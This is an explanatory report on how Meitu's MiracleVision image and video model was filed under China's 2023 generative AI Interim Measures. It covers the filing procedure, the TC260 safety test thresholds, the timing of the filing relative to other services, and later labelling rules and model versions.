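# Meitu's MiracleVision and its filing under China's 2023 generative AI measures

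## What did China's 2023 rules require of a model like MiracleVision?

MiracleVision is a generative AI model that produces images and video. It was developed by Meitu, a Chinese company. *Meitu unveils MiracleVision 3.0 AI model for content creation* (Fan, 2023) describes the company as known for its popular image-editing app. Meitu presented the model on 19 June 2023 at its Image Festival, along with six other products. In its announcement, Meitu (2023) named Asian portraits, traditional styles and commercial design as the model's strengths, and said it would supply AI capabilities to the company's entire product line. Any rule that applies to the model therefore affects many consumer apps. According to Meitu, MiracleVision completed its registration in January 2024, under rules introduced after the model's debut.

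### Whom the Interim Measures cover

The 2023 rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator and the ministries responsible for education, science, industry and policing. The CAC had released a stricter draft in April, according to *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023). The final version came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August 2023.

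The official Chinese text of the Measures is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Article 2 applies to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, so the Measures cover public image generators. It exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so Meitu could train MiracleVision and let its own designers use it without any obligations under the Measures.

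It is not entirely clear what counts as serving "the public." Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it offers its model only through a programming interface (API). Two other Han Kun lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), warned in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that selling to businesses does not automatically exempt a company either, because a business customer may use the model to serve the general public. They thought a test version could also count as a public service once it had enough users.

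The duty that concerns MiracleVision is in Article 17, which requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing. Neither the Interim Measures nor the two older sets of algorithm rules define that phrase, so one could argue that it does not cover a tool for making portraits. 解 and 赵 turned to a 2018 regulation whose examples include forums, short video, live streaming and mini-programs, and advised a broad reading, under which being open to unspecified users may be enough. Practice seems to have followed that reading. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, counts ordinary image generators among the services that must file.

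### From application to the list

Article 17 contains no procedure for generative models beyond a reference to older rules. The procedure grew up in practice, and the written guides came later. Shanghai issued its own only on 30 April 2024, according to Mok (2024), in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A fuller official description, also later than MiracleVision's filing, is the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. It has six steps:

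1. The company reports to the cyberspace office of its province and collects the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, following the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses the model in-house and sets up test accounts.
4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If satisfied, it sends the case up to the CAC. If not, it tells the company what to change, and the company submits again.
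6. The CAC reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical evaluation. A service that passes gets a filing number and a place on the public list. One that fails has to file afresh.

The documents include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation layer and one without, so officials can see both what the model produces by itself and what a customer would get.

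It is uncertain how closely this matches Meitu's experience. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 disagreed on basic points, such as whether provincial offices ran tests themselves or merely forwarded the papers. They agreed that the authorities cared most about content, and that a company might have to fine-tune its model several times before the CAC was satisfied. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the process usually takes two to five months. The central list appeared after MiracleVision's filing. DataGuidance's *CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services* (2024) dates the release to 2 April 2024 and gives the list's contents as the model's name, filing entity, territory and number.

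### What the tests measured

In August 2023, when the Measures took effect, 解 and 赵 could find no detailed rules for assessing a generative service. The first came on 11 October, when TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Comments closed two weeks later, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2023). Companies filing in January 2024 had only the draft version to work from. Under the draft, a provider must assess itself against every item before applying to file and submit the results with its application. If the company does the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for security and legal compliance must sign the report.

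The measuring rod is a catalogue of 31 risks, which runs from incitement to subvert state power through discrimination to copyright infringement and defamation. The draft sets these pass marks:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, by keyword and classifier | 10% of the data | 98% free of the 31 risks |
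| Model output, by hand, by keyword and by classifier | 1,000 test questions for each method | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and has to blacklist any data source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. The last two rows of the table are probably the hardest to satisfy together, since a company can fail by blocking too much or too little. The questions a model must answer include some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

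These tests seem designed for a chatbot, though some apply easily to an image model. MiracleVision users type prompts, which a keyword filter can check, and a refusal means that no picture appears. Judging the output is harder because keyword searches don't work on pictures, and the draft offers no separate method for images. A person or an image classifier has to check each one.

Other provisions apply directly to image models. The draft calls for several sources of training images, and for written consent or another lawful basis before a company trains on biometric data such as faces. Unauthorised use of a person's likeness is one of the 31 risks. Generated pictures must carry a visible notice, a hidden watermark and a label in the file's metadata, which adds detail to the labelling duty in Article 12 of the Interim Measures. The clauses on faces and likeness arguably affected Meitu most,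 because it advertised MiracleVision's Asian portraits.

The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came out on 29 February 2024, too late for Meitu's application. It kept every number in the table, so the draft is a fair guide to what the authorities had in mind. It dropped the separate clause on faces but still required consent for sensitive personal data. Unlike the draft, it also let a specialised model decline topics outside its field, which an image generator might well want to do. The only version that deals with images properly is the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025. Its test methods require question banks that cover images,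 audio and video, and a sample of 4,000 training items from each type of data.

### Three procedures with similar names

Article 17 mentions only an "algorithm filing", which already existed. The more demanding procedure described above is separate, and lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise call the combination a "dual registration system". Because both are called filings, a company that has completed only the easier one can truthfully announce that it has filed.

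China introduced algorithm filing in rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, and later rules extended it to "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media. A company fills in an online form about itself, its algorithm and the products that use it, and attaches a self-assessment. The legal time limit for the review is 30 working days, though 解 and 赵 reported that two to three months was normal. CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023), from a think tank under the industry ministry, gives the example of Baidu, which files its "Wenxin" algorithm and links it to the Ernie Bot app and website. Image generators were already on the first deep-synthesis list, from June 2023, according to TechNode's *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023).

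The filing itself concerns the generative service. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) names Ernie Bot among the services on the CAC's list, so Baidu went through both procedures for one product.

Application registration is for an app or function that calls a model somebody has already filed. A typical case would be a shopping app whose assistant uses Ernie Bot's model through an API. According to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, this route requires no security assessment report. Local offices registered 105 such applications in 2024, according to MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025). Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant, however, went through the full filing even though it draws on ByteDance's Skylark model, as the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First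 Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) shows. Meitu presented MiracleVision as the base model for other products, so application registration would not have fitted.

### A record or a licence?

The Chinese word for the filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but English-language news reports often call it "approval". In early 2024 the technology site The Decoder wrote that China had approved more than 40 models, and TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025) described as approved the 346 services that Xinhua called "filed". Scholars also differ on whether the process amounts to registration or approval. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators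 treated registration as a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

The wording of the law better supports Zhang's side. Duan and colleagues found no statute or regulation that created an administrative licence specifically for generative AI services. The April draft would have required a security assessment before a provider served the public, but Article 17 as adopted does not require the assessment to come first. It refers to algorithm rules that give a provider ten working days after starting a service to file, which would make little sense if the filing were a permit.

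The procedure, however, resembles licensing. TC260's draft refers to a filing application for the "online launch" of a service, and officials test the model through special accounts before they issue a number. They can send it back any number of times. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but this makes little practical difference to a company that cannot launch until it succeeds. Official language has also moved closer to that of licensing. The Beijing Municipal Government, for example, described the Mercedes-Benz assistant as "approved for operation". 解 and 赵 recount that even before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps and told their developers that they lacked the necessary licence.

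Sheehan's reading therefore describes the launch of a new public service better, though the evidence has limits. Bit Wise's lawyers are anonymous and spoke a few months after MiracleVision's filing, and Sheehan commented on a draft of the study. The CAC doesn't publish refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often it holds a model back.

The term "licence" fits less well for a service already on offer. Under Article 21 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's text, penalties are set by existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws do not cover a violation, the authorities begin with a warning or an order to correct it, and suspend the service only if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Measures contain no transitional clause for services that were online before 15 August 2023.

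## When was MiracleVision filed, and how early was that?

Meitu says MiracleVision completed its filing in January 2024, about five months after the Interim Measures took effect. The exact day is unknown. The CAC counted 64 services that had filed by the end of 2023, so MiracleVision came well after Baidu's Ernie Bot but long before most of the services now on the list.

### What Meitu said, and when

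In the press release on its 2024 results, dated 18 March 2025, Meitu (2025) wrote that MiracleVision "was registered" under the Interim Measures "in January 2024". That sentence, published more than a year after the event, is the only source for the month. The earliest known mention of the filing is in the release on its 2023 results, dated 15 March 2024, where Meitu (2024) reported that MiracleVision "has successfully registered" but didn't give a date. The filing therefore happened by mid-March 2024, and no conflicting date has surfaced.

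Meitu's statement should be read with some caution because the company has an interest in appearing compliant. But the CAC's list had been public for almost a year by the time Meitu named a month, so a false claim to be on it would have been easy to expose.

The meaning of "registered" is less clear, because several Chinese procedures are called that in English. Meitu most likely meant the full filing of a generative AI service, because it cited the Interim Measures, as does the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on such filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). This evidence isn't conclusive, since Article 17 of the Measures also mentions an algorithm filing, but a company that had completed only the algorithm filing would more naturally have cited the older algorithm rules.

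No announcement from January itself has been found in English or Chinese. Meitu's English news index lists nothing between a brand award, posted on 2 January 2024, and the annual results of 15 March. This gap is weak evidence that Meitu kept quiet, because the index also omits much bigger news from the same period. Meitu announced on 2 February that it was acquiring Zcool, a large online community for designers, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* (2024). A short Chinese notice about the filing could well exist, since Frontis, a Beijing AI company, announced its own filings that month in a post on its official account.

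Even so, Meitu doesn't seem to have treated the filing as major news for investors. The chairman's statement in the results announcement, published through the Hong Kong stock exchange, doesn't mention it. The statement does cover MiracleVision's launch in June 2023 and a blind test with more than 600 designers and app users, in which the model came first for the aesthetic quality of its images. The March 2024 press release mentions the filing only in half a sentence, alongside the news that all Meitu products now had access to the model.

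Baidu handled the same event differently. KrASIA (2023), in an article adapted from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that Ernie Bot received approval at around 11 p.m. on 30 August 2023. Baidu quickly announced the news on its official accounts and opened the app for download at the same time. Meitu may have had nothing new to launch, because some MiracleVision services were already on offer before January, whereas Baidu had a waiting list to remove that night.

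According to DataGuidance, the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) list gives the filing entity, its territory and the filing number, all of which Meitu's two releases omit. The filer was probably one of the group's mainland companies, since the listed parent is a Cayman Islands company. One candidate is Xiamen Meitu Networks Technology, which would have applied through the provincial office in Fujian. Customers should also be able to find the filing number, because the CAC tells providers in its 2026 notice to show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's detail page.

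If the process took two to five months, as ChinaTalk estimates, counting back from the filing date means Meitu applied between August and November 2023. That would be fairly soon after the Measures took effect, and perhaps before the first draft of the test standard came out in October.

### The batches

Until April 2024 there was no official list to consult, and outsiders followed the filings through news reports. Journalists sorted them into batches:

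| Reported | Models | Companies and institutes include |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 August 2023 | 8 to 11 | Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 4 November 2023 | 11 | Ant Group, NetEase Youdao, Zhihu, Moonshot AI, Kingsoft Office, Meituan |
| By the end of 2023 | 4 | Alibaba, for its Quark model, and Zhongke Wenge |
| 26 January 2024 | 14 | Xiaomi, 01.AI, 4Paradigm, BOSS Zhipin, Frontis |

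Most of the table comes from *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024), an article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost that looks back over the earlier groups. It does not name MiracleVision in any of them. The November group includes Meituan, a company unrelated to Meitu despite the similar name.

Counts of the August group vary. KrASIA counted eight organisations, five from Beijing and three from Shanghai, while Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* reports 11 models. Since KrASIA's eight are all from those two cities, the other three may have filed elsewhere in the country. TMTPost gave "about 10" in *Green Light Given to 11 AI Large Models in China* (2023) and "more than eight" in a January 2024 article. Alibaba is not among KrASIA's eight, and TMTPost mentions its Quark model only among the filings that companies had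 announced by the end of 2023.

The January group matters most here because it falls in the month Meitu gives. TMTPost counted 14 models from 13 companies and called it the largest group so far. Five of the 14 entries were new features of existing products, such as a CV-rewriting tool on the recruitment site Zhaopin. Two were visual models somewhat similar to MiracleVision: "Moxiaoxian", filed by Frontis, which generates product shots and pictures of fashion models for clothing and beauty brands, and Xinyi Video, which TMTPost described as the first video model to win approval.

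That last claim may be wrong. Meitu's results announcement lists image-to-video among the features MiracleVision was built to power, so if Meitu filed in early January, it may have preceded Xinyi Video. The order is unclear because no exact date is available for either filing.

MiracleVision's absence from the group is only weak evidence against the January date. TMTPost published its article on 26 January, too early to include a filing made in the last five days of the month. The list may also have been incomplete. Companies announced their filings separately, with 4Paradigm doing so on the Tuesday of that week and Frontis on the Friday. When TMTPost asked Xiaomi about its assistant, the company said it was unaware of any approval, and other companies had not replied by publication. A "batch" here is a group of filings that reporters heard about at around the same time, so it could easily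 leave out a company that made no announcement.

### Why the press counted fewer filings than the CAC

Judging by the official figures, the press seems to have missed many filings. In late January 2024, TMTPost put the national total at "over 40". But *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the CAC later counted 64 services filed by December 2023. The press total was therefore at least 20 or so too low, even though it covered almost a month more.

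The figure of 64 matches the following year's numbers. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filed services at the end of 2024, of which 238 were new that year, leaving 64 from before. Both sets of numbers come from the CAC, so the match shows only that its accounts are consistent.

TMTPost doesn't explain how it reached its total, but adding up the known filings gives a similar number. Jiemian's 11 models from August, the 11 from November, the four announced by the end of the year and the 14 from January make 40. Qihoo 360 also opened its chatbot to the public in September, making 41. The press figure therefore looks like a running total of publicly disclosed filings. By that count, reporters knew of about 27 filings at the end of 2023, less than half of the official number.

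The most likely reason is that the CAC had not yet published its list, so a filing became known only if the company announced it or a journalist found out. Confusion with the older algorithm filing is less likely. TMTPost separately counted more than 240 large-model and AI projects on the deep-synthesis list, and adding those would have made its total too high.

Reporters may also have missed Meitu's filing because it came from Xiamen. TMTPost's descriptions place at least four of the 13 companies in the January group in Beijing, and KrASIA's first eight organisations were all from Beijing or Shanghai. This is a guess, but if reporters had better contacts in those two cities, they would have been more likely to overlook a filing from elsewhere, even by a company as well known as Meitu.

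### MiracleVision's place in the order

If MiracleVision was filed in January 2024, as Meitu says, it was the 65th service to file at the earliest. Its latest possible place is less certain because Cui gives no total for the end of January. Cui's next figure is 188, for August 2024, an increase of 124 in about eight months, or roughly 15 a month. If January was a typical month, MiracleVision came between 65th and 80th. TMTPost's count of 14 models for January fits that pace, but its list was probably incomplete, so the real number could be higher.

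The number of filed services rose to 302 at the end of 2024, and an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) put it at more than 490 in July 2025. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had counted 1,245 filed services, plus 955 registered applications. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the filing, about twice as many as in all of 2023. On the estimate above, MiracleVision is among roughly the first 6% of all filed services.

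MiracleVision's filing was also early compared with the number of Chinese organisations that had a model to file. According to a Beijing white paper cited by TMTPost, 254 companies and academic institutions had models of over a billion parameters in October 2023. Only 64 services had been filed by the end of that year, so at most about a quarter of these organisations had filed one. Some of the others didn't need to file because they used their models only in-house.

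MiracleVision's filing came about seven months after Meitu presented the model in June 2023, which was not an unusual wait. Baidu had begun invitation-only tests of Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, five and a half months before its approval. According to TMTPost's dates, Xinyi Video took about six months and 4Paradigm's Shishuo about 11, while 01.AI, the start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, took only about two. These intervals are a poor measure of how fast the regulator worked, because a company may apply long after it presents a model, and nobody could file under the Interim Measures before 15 August 2023.

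Comparing MiracleVision with other image and video generators would be more useful, because it competes with them. KrASIA expected the first approved companies to gain a head start in the Chinese market, but it was writing about language models, and most of the products it described were chatbots or general-purpose models. In the groups the press reported, models built specifically to produce pictures or video first appear in January 2024, the month of Meitu's filing. MiracleVision may therefore have been one of the first dedicated visual generators to file, even with 64 services ahead of it. However, MiniMax, which was in the August group, already had a text-to-visual model, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Zidong Taichu handled images as well as text. The press also missed more than half of the 2023 filings, some of which may have been for image generators.

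## What did the filing allow Meitu to offer the public?

Judging by Meitu's announcements, the filing let it offer the public very little new. In 2023 anyone could make pictures with MiracleVision on a website, and businesses could buy access to the model a month before the filing. The filing probably gave these services a firmer legal basis and made it easier for other companies to build public products on the model.

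### What was live before January 2024

MiracleVision had an early public outlet in WHEE, an AI image-making tool that Meitu released on 19 June 2023, the day it presented the model. When version 3.0 came out on 9 October, Meitu (2023) invited users to try it on WHEE's website and reported that the tool had already generated over 5.5 million "AI effects". By then, the Interim Measures had been in force for eight weeks.

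It is harder to tell how far version 3.0 spread beyond WHEE. Meitu's headline called it "seamlessly integrated" into the company's image and design products, but the text beneath described the integration as still to come, as did Fan on the same day. Unlike these, php.cn's *Meitu Xiuxiu has launched the latest self-developed large model*, a rough English repost of a Chinese article, describes users turning doodles into pictures with version 3.0 in Meitu Xiuxiu, the company's main app. The detail makes this believable, but a single repost is weak evidence.

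Version 4.0 followed on 5 December 2023, adding video generation and design functions such as vector graphics. Meitu (2023) said it would reach the Meitu app, BeautyCam, Wink, X-Design and WHEE from January 2024. Meitu immediately released WHEE's mobile app in the app stores and opened the model's commercial API "to the public". The app presumably ran an older version at first, since version 4.0 wasn't due on WHEE until January. Meitu didn't say which version the API supplied.

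The company also said that MiracleVision had "already served 1.745 million e-commerce users". These were mostly merchants who needed product pictures and advertisements.

In March 2024, after the filing, Meitu said the model was accessible in all its products and "fully opened" to business clients. Besides the API, clients could now use a software development kit (SDK) to build the model's functions into their own apps, subscribe to online software (SaaS), or have a model trained for them.

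| Offering | Before January 2024 | By 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| WHEE website | Live, with version 3.0 from October | Live |
| WHEE mobile app | Live from December | Live |
| Version 3.0 in Meitu's other apps | Announced; live in the main app, according to php.cn | Model live in all products, version not stated |
| Version 4.0 in Meitu's apps | Announced for January 2024 | Model live in all products, version not stated |
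| Commercial API | Open from December | Open |
| SDK, SaaS and model training | Not among the 2023 announcements of the model | Open to business clients |

The phrase "all products" is a poor guide to what changed, because Meitu had already said at the June 2023 launch that the model was providing AI capabilities for its entire product line. The clearer changes are the release of version 4.0, assuming Meitu kept to its schedule, and the wider choice for businesses.

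Version 4.0's rollout and the filing both fell in January, and Meitu may have held the version back until the filing came through. Version 3.0 had opened on WHEE's website the day it was announced, whereas version 4.0 opened at least four weeks after its announcement. But Meitu gave no reason for the delay, which could also have been part of an ordinary staged release.

### Why public use could come before the filing

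Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence or mobilise the public. The public had been using MiracleVision for months before its filing, so either that use had some other legal basis or the authorities tolerated it in the meantime.

A limited test seems an unlikely explanation, because Meitu did not describe WHEE as a test in its announcements and anyone can download the app from an app store. Some competitors did start with limited tests. In July 2023, Alibaba Cloud (2023) offered its image model, Tongyi Wanxiang, to enterprise customers in China for beta testing, and Baidu first tested Ernie Bot by invitation. Calling WHEE a test might not have helped Meitu anyway, because the Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵 warned that a test with enough users can count as a public service.

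Meitu's supply of the model to businesses explains somewhat more. A shop that uses MiracleVision to make its own product photos is not itself offering generative AI to the public, so Article 2 exempts the shop. It is doubtful that Article 2 also exempts Meitu, because a tool open to any merchant who signs up has an audience of unspecified users, which 解 and 赵 treated as a sign that Article 17 applies. This explanation also doesn't cover WHEE. Meitu's founder, Wu Xinhong, told Fujian Daily in 2024 that the company would not focus its strategy on selling the model.

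By the summer of 2023, Meitu also had little basis for doubting that an image editor could influence public opinion in the sense of Article 17. The CAC's June list of filed deep-synthesis algorithms included image generators, and Global Times' *Nation lists 41 generative AI development trends* (2023) mentions video generation and face fusion as well. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) describes the companies on the list as providers "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The regulator was therefore accepting image tools under the same legal test before the Interim Measures took effect. Some of these companies may have filed out of caution, so the list doesn't prove that every image tool had to file.

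In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a guide from the law firm Guantao, 王 and 杨 interpret the test as broadly as 解 and 赵, who also count functions for posting or commenting as a sign that a service meets it. Meitu had something close to this, as creators could sell their own AI effects on its platform, according to php.cn.

An earlier algorithm filing would be the best legal explanation, if Meitu had made one. The Cyberspace Administration of China's deep-synthesis rules had applied since 10 January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI law (解, 任 and 周, 2026), notes that they expressly cover image generation. If a service meets the public-opinion test, both its operator and its technology supplier must file. Meitu had reason to deal with these rules early, because its AI painting feature had been online since November 2022 and had topped Japan's App Store, according to Fujian Daily.

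Article 15 of the same rules fits Meitu unusually well because it requires a security assessment from anyone who supplies models or templates that generate or edit faces. As 解 and 赵 quote it, this duty doesn't depend on the public-opinion test. If Meitu had completed such an assessment and an algorithm filing by autumn 2023, it could have argued that it already met Article 17, which mentions no other filing.

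It is not established whether Meitu had done either. *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms* (Zhang, 2023) names Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and iFlytek among the companies on the June list, but not Meitu. The CAC published a third list on 5 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Third CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. A Meitu entry on that list would match the month Meitu gives for MiracleVision, but it would belong to the older procedure.

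Perhaps Meitu most likely kept its existing services running while the authorities reviewed its application. The rules leave some room for this because they allow filing shortly after launch and have no transitional clause. The legal scholar 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, would treat algorithm filing as an "administrative fact", roughly an act that records something without conferring a right.

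All this is inference. No regulator is known to have acted against Meitu over its 2023 services, and the order of events doesn't by itself establish a breach.

### What the filing made easier

Meitu's business clients probably got the most concrete benefit. A company that builds a public app on someone else's model can itself count as a provider of generative AI, but if that model has been filed, the company can use the lighter application registration. MiracleVision was not yet a filed model when the commercial API opened in December 2023. It became one in January 2024, although the local registration procedure may have taken longer to develop.

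The filing may also have helped Meitu win customers. In August 2023, 解 and 赵 predicted that clients in heavily regulated industries such as finance, telecoms and healthcare would demand this kind of compliance from their suppliers. Meitu targeted e-commerce, advertising, games, animation and film, so the effect was perhaps modest. Still, the company mentioned its registration just before telling business clients how they could use the model.

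It is less clear whether Meitu must register each of its own apps that calls the filed model, because the guide from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau doesn't address this. Meitu has never published a breakdown of which procedure covers each product, and the statement that MiracleVision is in all its products doesn't provide that information.

### What the filing left out

The filing does not measure the quality of the model's images. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, lists the aims of algorithm filing as transparency and the security of products and information. Generative services are also tested for forbidden content and unnecessary refusals, but a model can pass these tests and still produce ugly images. A December 2023 report by Meitu and the design community Zcool named imprecision, imperfect results and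 copyright as the main problems of AI design tools, and of these only copyright overlaps with the filing's tests.

The filing also does not cover users abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so an app offered in Japan or Indonesia does not need the filing for its local users, and having it gives the app no rights there. At the end of 2024, more than a third of Meitu's monthly users were outside mainland China (94.51 million of 266 million).

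Meitu's duties inside China also continued after the filing, and the labelling rules have since become stricter. The deep-synthesis rules already required hidden identifiers, plus visible labels on content that might confuse people, according to Asia Growth Partners' *Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*. New measures and a mandatory national standard took effect on 1 September 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) sets out what they require:

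- Providers must put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and hidden labels in the files' metadata.
- If users can download or export the content, the exported file must carry the visible label too.
- App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI, and check their labelling materials.
- People who post AI-generated content online must declare it.

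The rule on exports matters a lot to Meitu because people use its apps to make pictures they can save and share. The rule also makes the line between retouching and generation important. Meitu's AI tools can smooth a complexion or invent a portrait, and the company has to decide which results it must label. In March 2024, Meitu said that about 83% of the images and videos its users processed each day involved AI features, but that figure covers far more than pictures made from a prompt.

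### New versions

Meitu has replaced the model at least twice since the filing. Version 5 came out on 12 June 2024, when Meitu (2024) described a new architecture and capabilities across images, video, audio and text. The company also presented MOKI, a tool for making short films with the model. Fujian Daily reported that MOKI would go online on 31 July. Version 6 followed on 17 June 2026. Meitu (2026) said it accepts text, images, video and audio as input and uses a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which different parts of the model handle different inputs.

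The rules don't settle whether such changes need a fresh filing. Article 17 requires providers to amend or cancel a filing under the algorithm rules (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), so companies must have some way to report changes. But the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau gives no separate steps for a new version of a filed model and doesn't say how large a change must be before the company has to file again.

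The 2018 rules on security assessment are a better guide. As 解 and 赵 explain, a provider must assess itself again when new technology greatly changes what a service does and therefore its capacity to influence or mobilise the public. A large increase in users can also require a new assessment. Under these rules, a faster version of an image generator might not need one, but adding video could.

The question may have arisen in the same month as the filing. If Meitu applied between August and November 2023, the authorities probably received version 3.0 or an earlier one, but version 4.0 was due in the apps from January. Meitu has not said which version it filed, and it could have updated its application during the review.

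Meitu mentioned no new filing when it launched versions 5 and 6. In March 2025, nine months after version 5 came out, it still cited only its January 2024 registration. This suggests that the company considered the original filing sufficient, perhaps with amendments it did not announce.

### Other companies' models

MiracleVision is also no longer the only generative model in Meitu's apps. In March 2025, Meitu said it was using other "excellent models" to complement its own. That September, Meitu (2025) announced that Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang models would support video features such as "AI Animation" in the Meitu app, Wink, Kaipai and RoboNeo.

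MiracleVision's filing would not by itself cover a feature that runs on Alibaba's model. If Alibaba has filed that model and Meitu calls it directly, application registration would be the natural route. The route is less clear if Meitu adapts the model. Meitu said the partnership would also improve the training of its own specialised models, and a model retrained with another company's technology may not fit a procedure meant for direct calls. Meitu didn't explain in its announcement how it handled either case.

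Outside models nevertheless seem to handle only a small share of calls. According to Meitu, MiracleVision handled an average of 96.3% of calls to generative AI features in its photo and video products from January to May 2026. 北京商报's *美图“追风”AI* (2026) attributes the 96.3% to version 6, but that version came out only in June, so the calls must have gone mainly to earlier versions. Because the figure counts calls, it doesn't show how many features or how much revenue depend on outside models. Meitu also didn't say whether the figure includes users abroad, whom the filing doesn't cover.

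*美图的AI生意，开始走向交付* (申, 2026) quotes Meitu's chief product officer, Chen Jianyi, as saying that the company can test an idea with an outside model while it is unclear whether customers will pay, and invest in its own model once the idea has proved its commercial value. A feature could therefore start on a model that another company has filed and later move to MiracleVision. Its legal basis would change, but it would look the same to the user.
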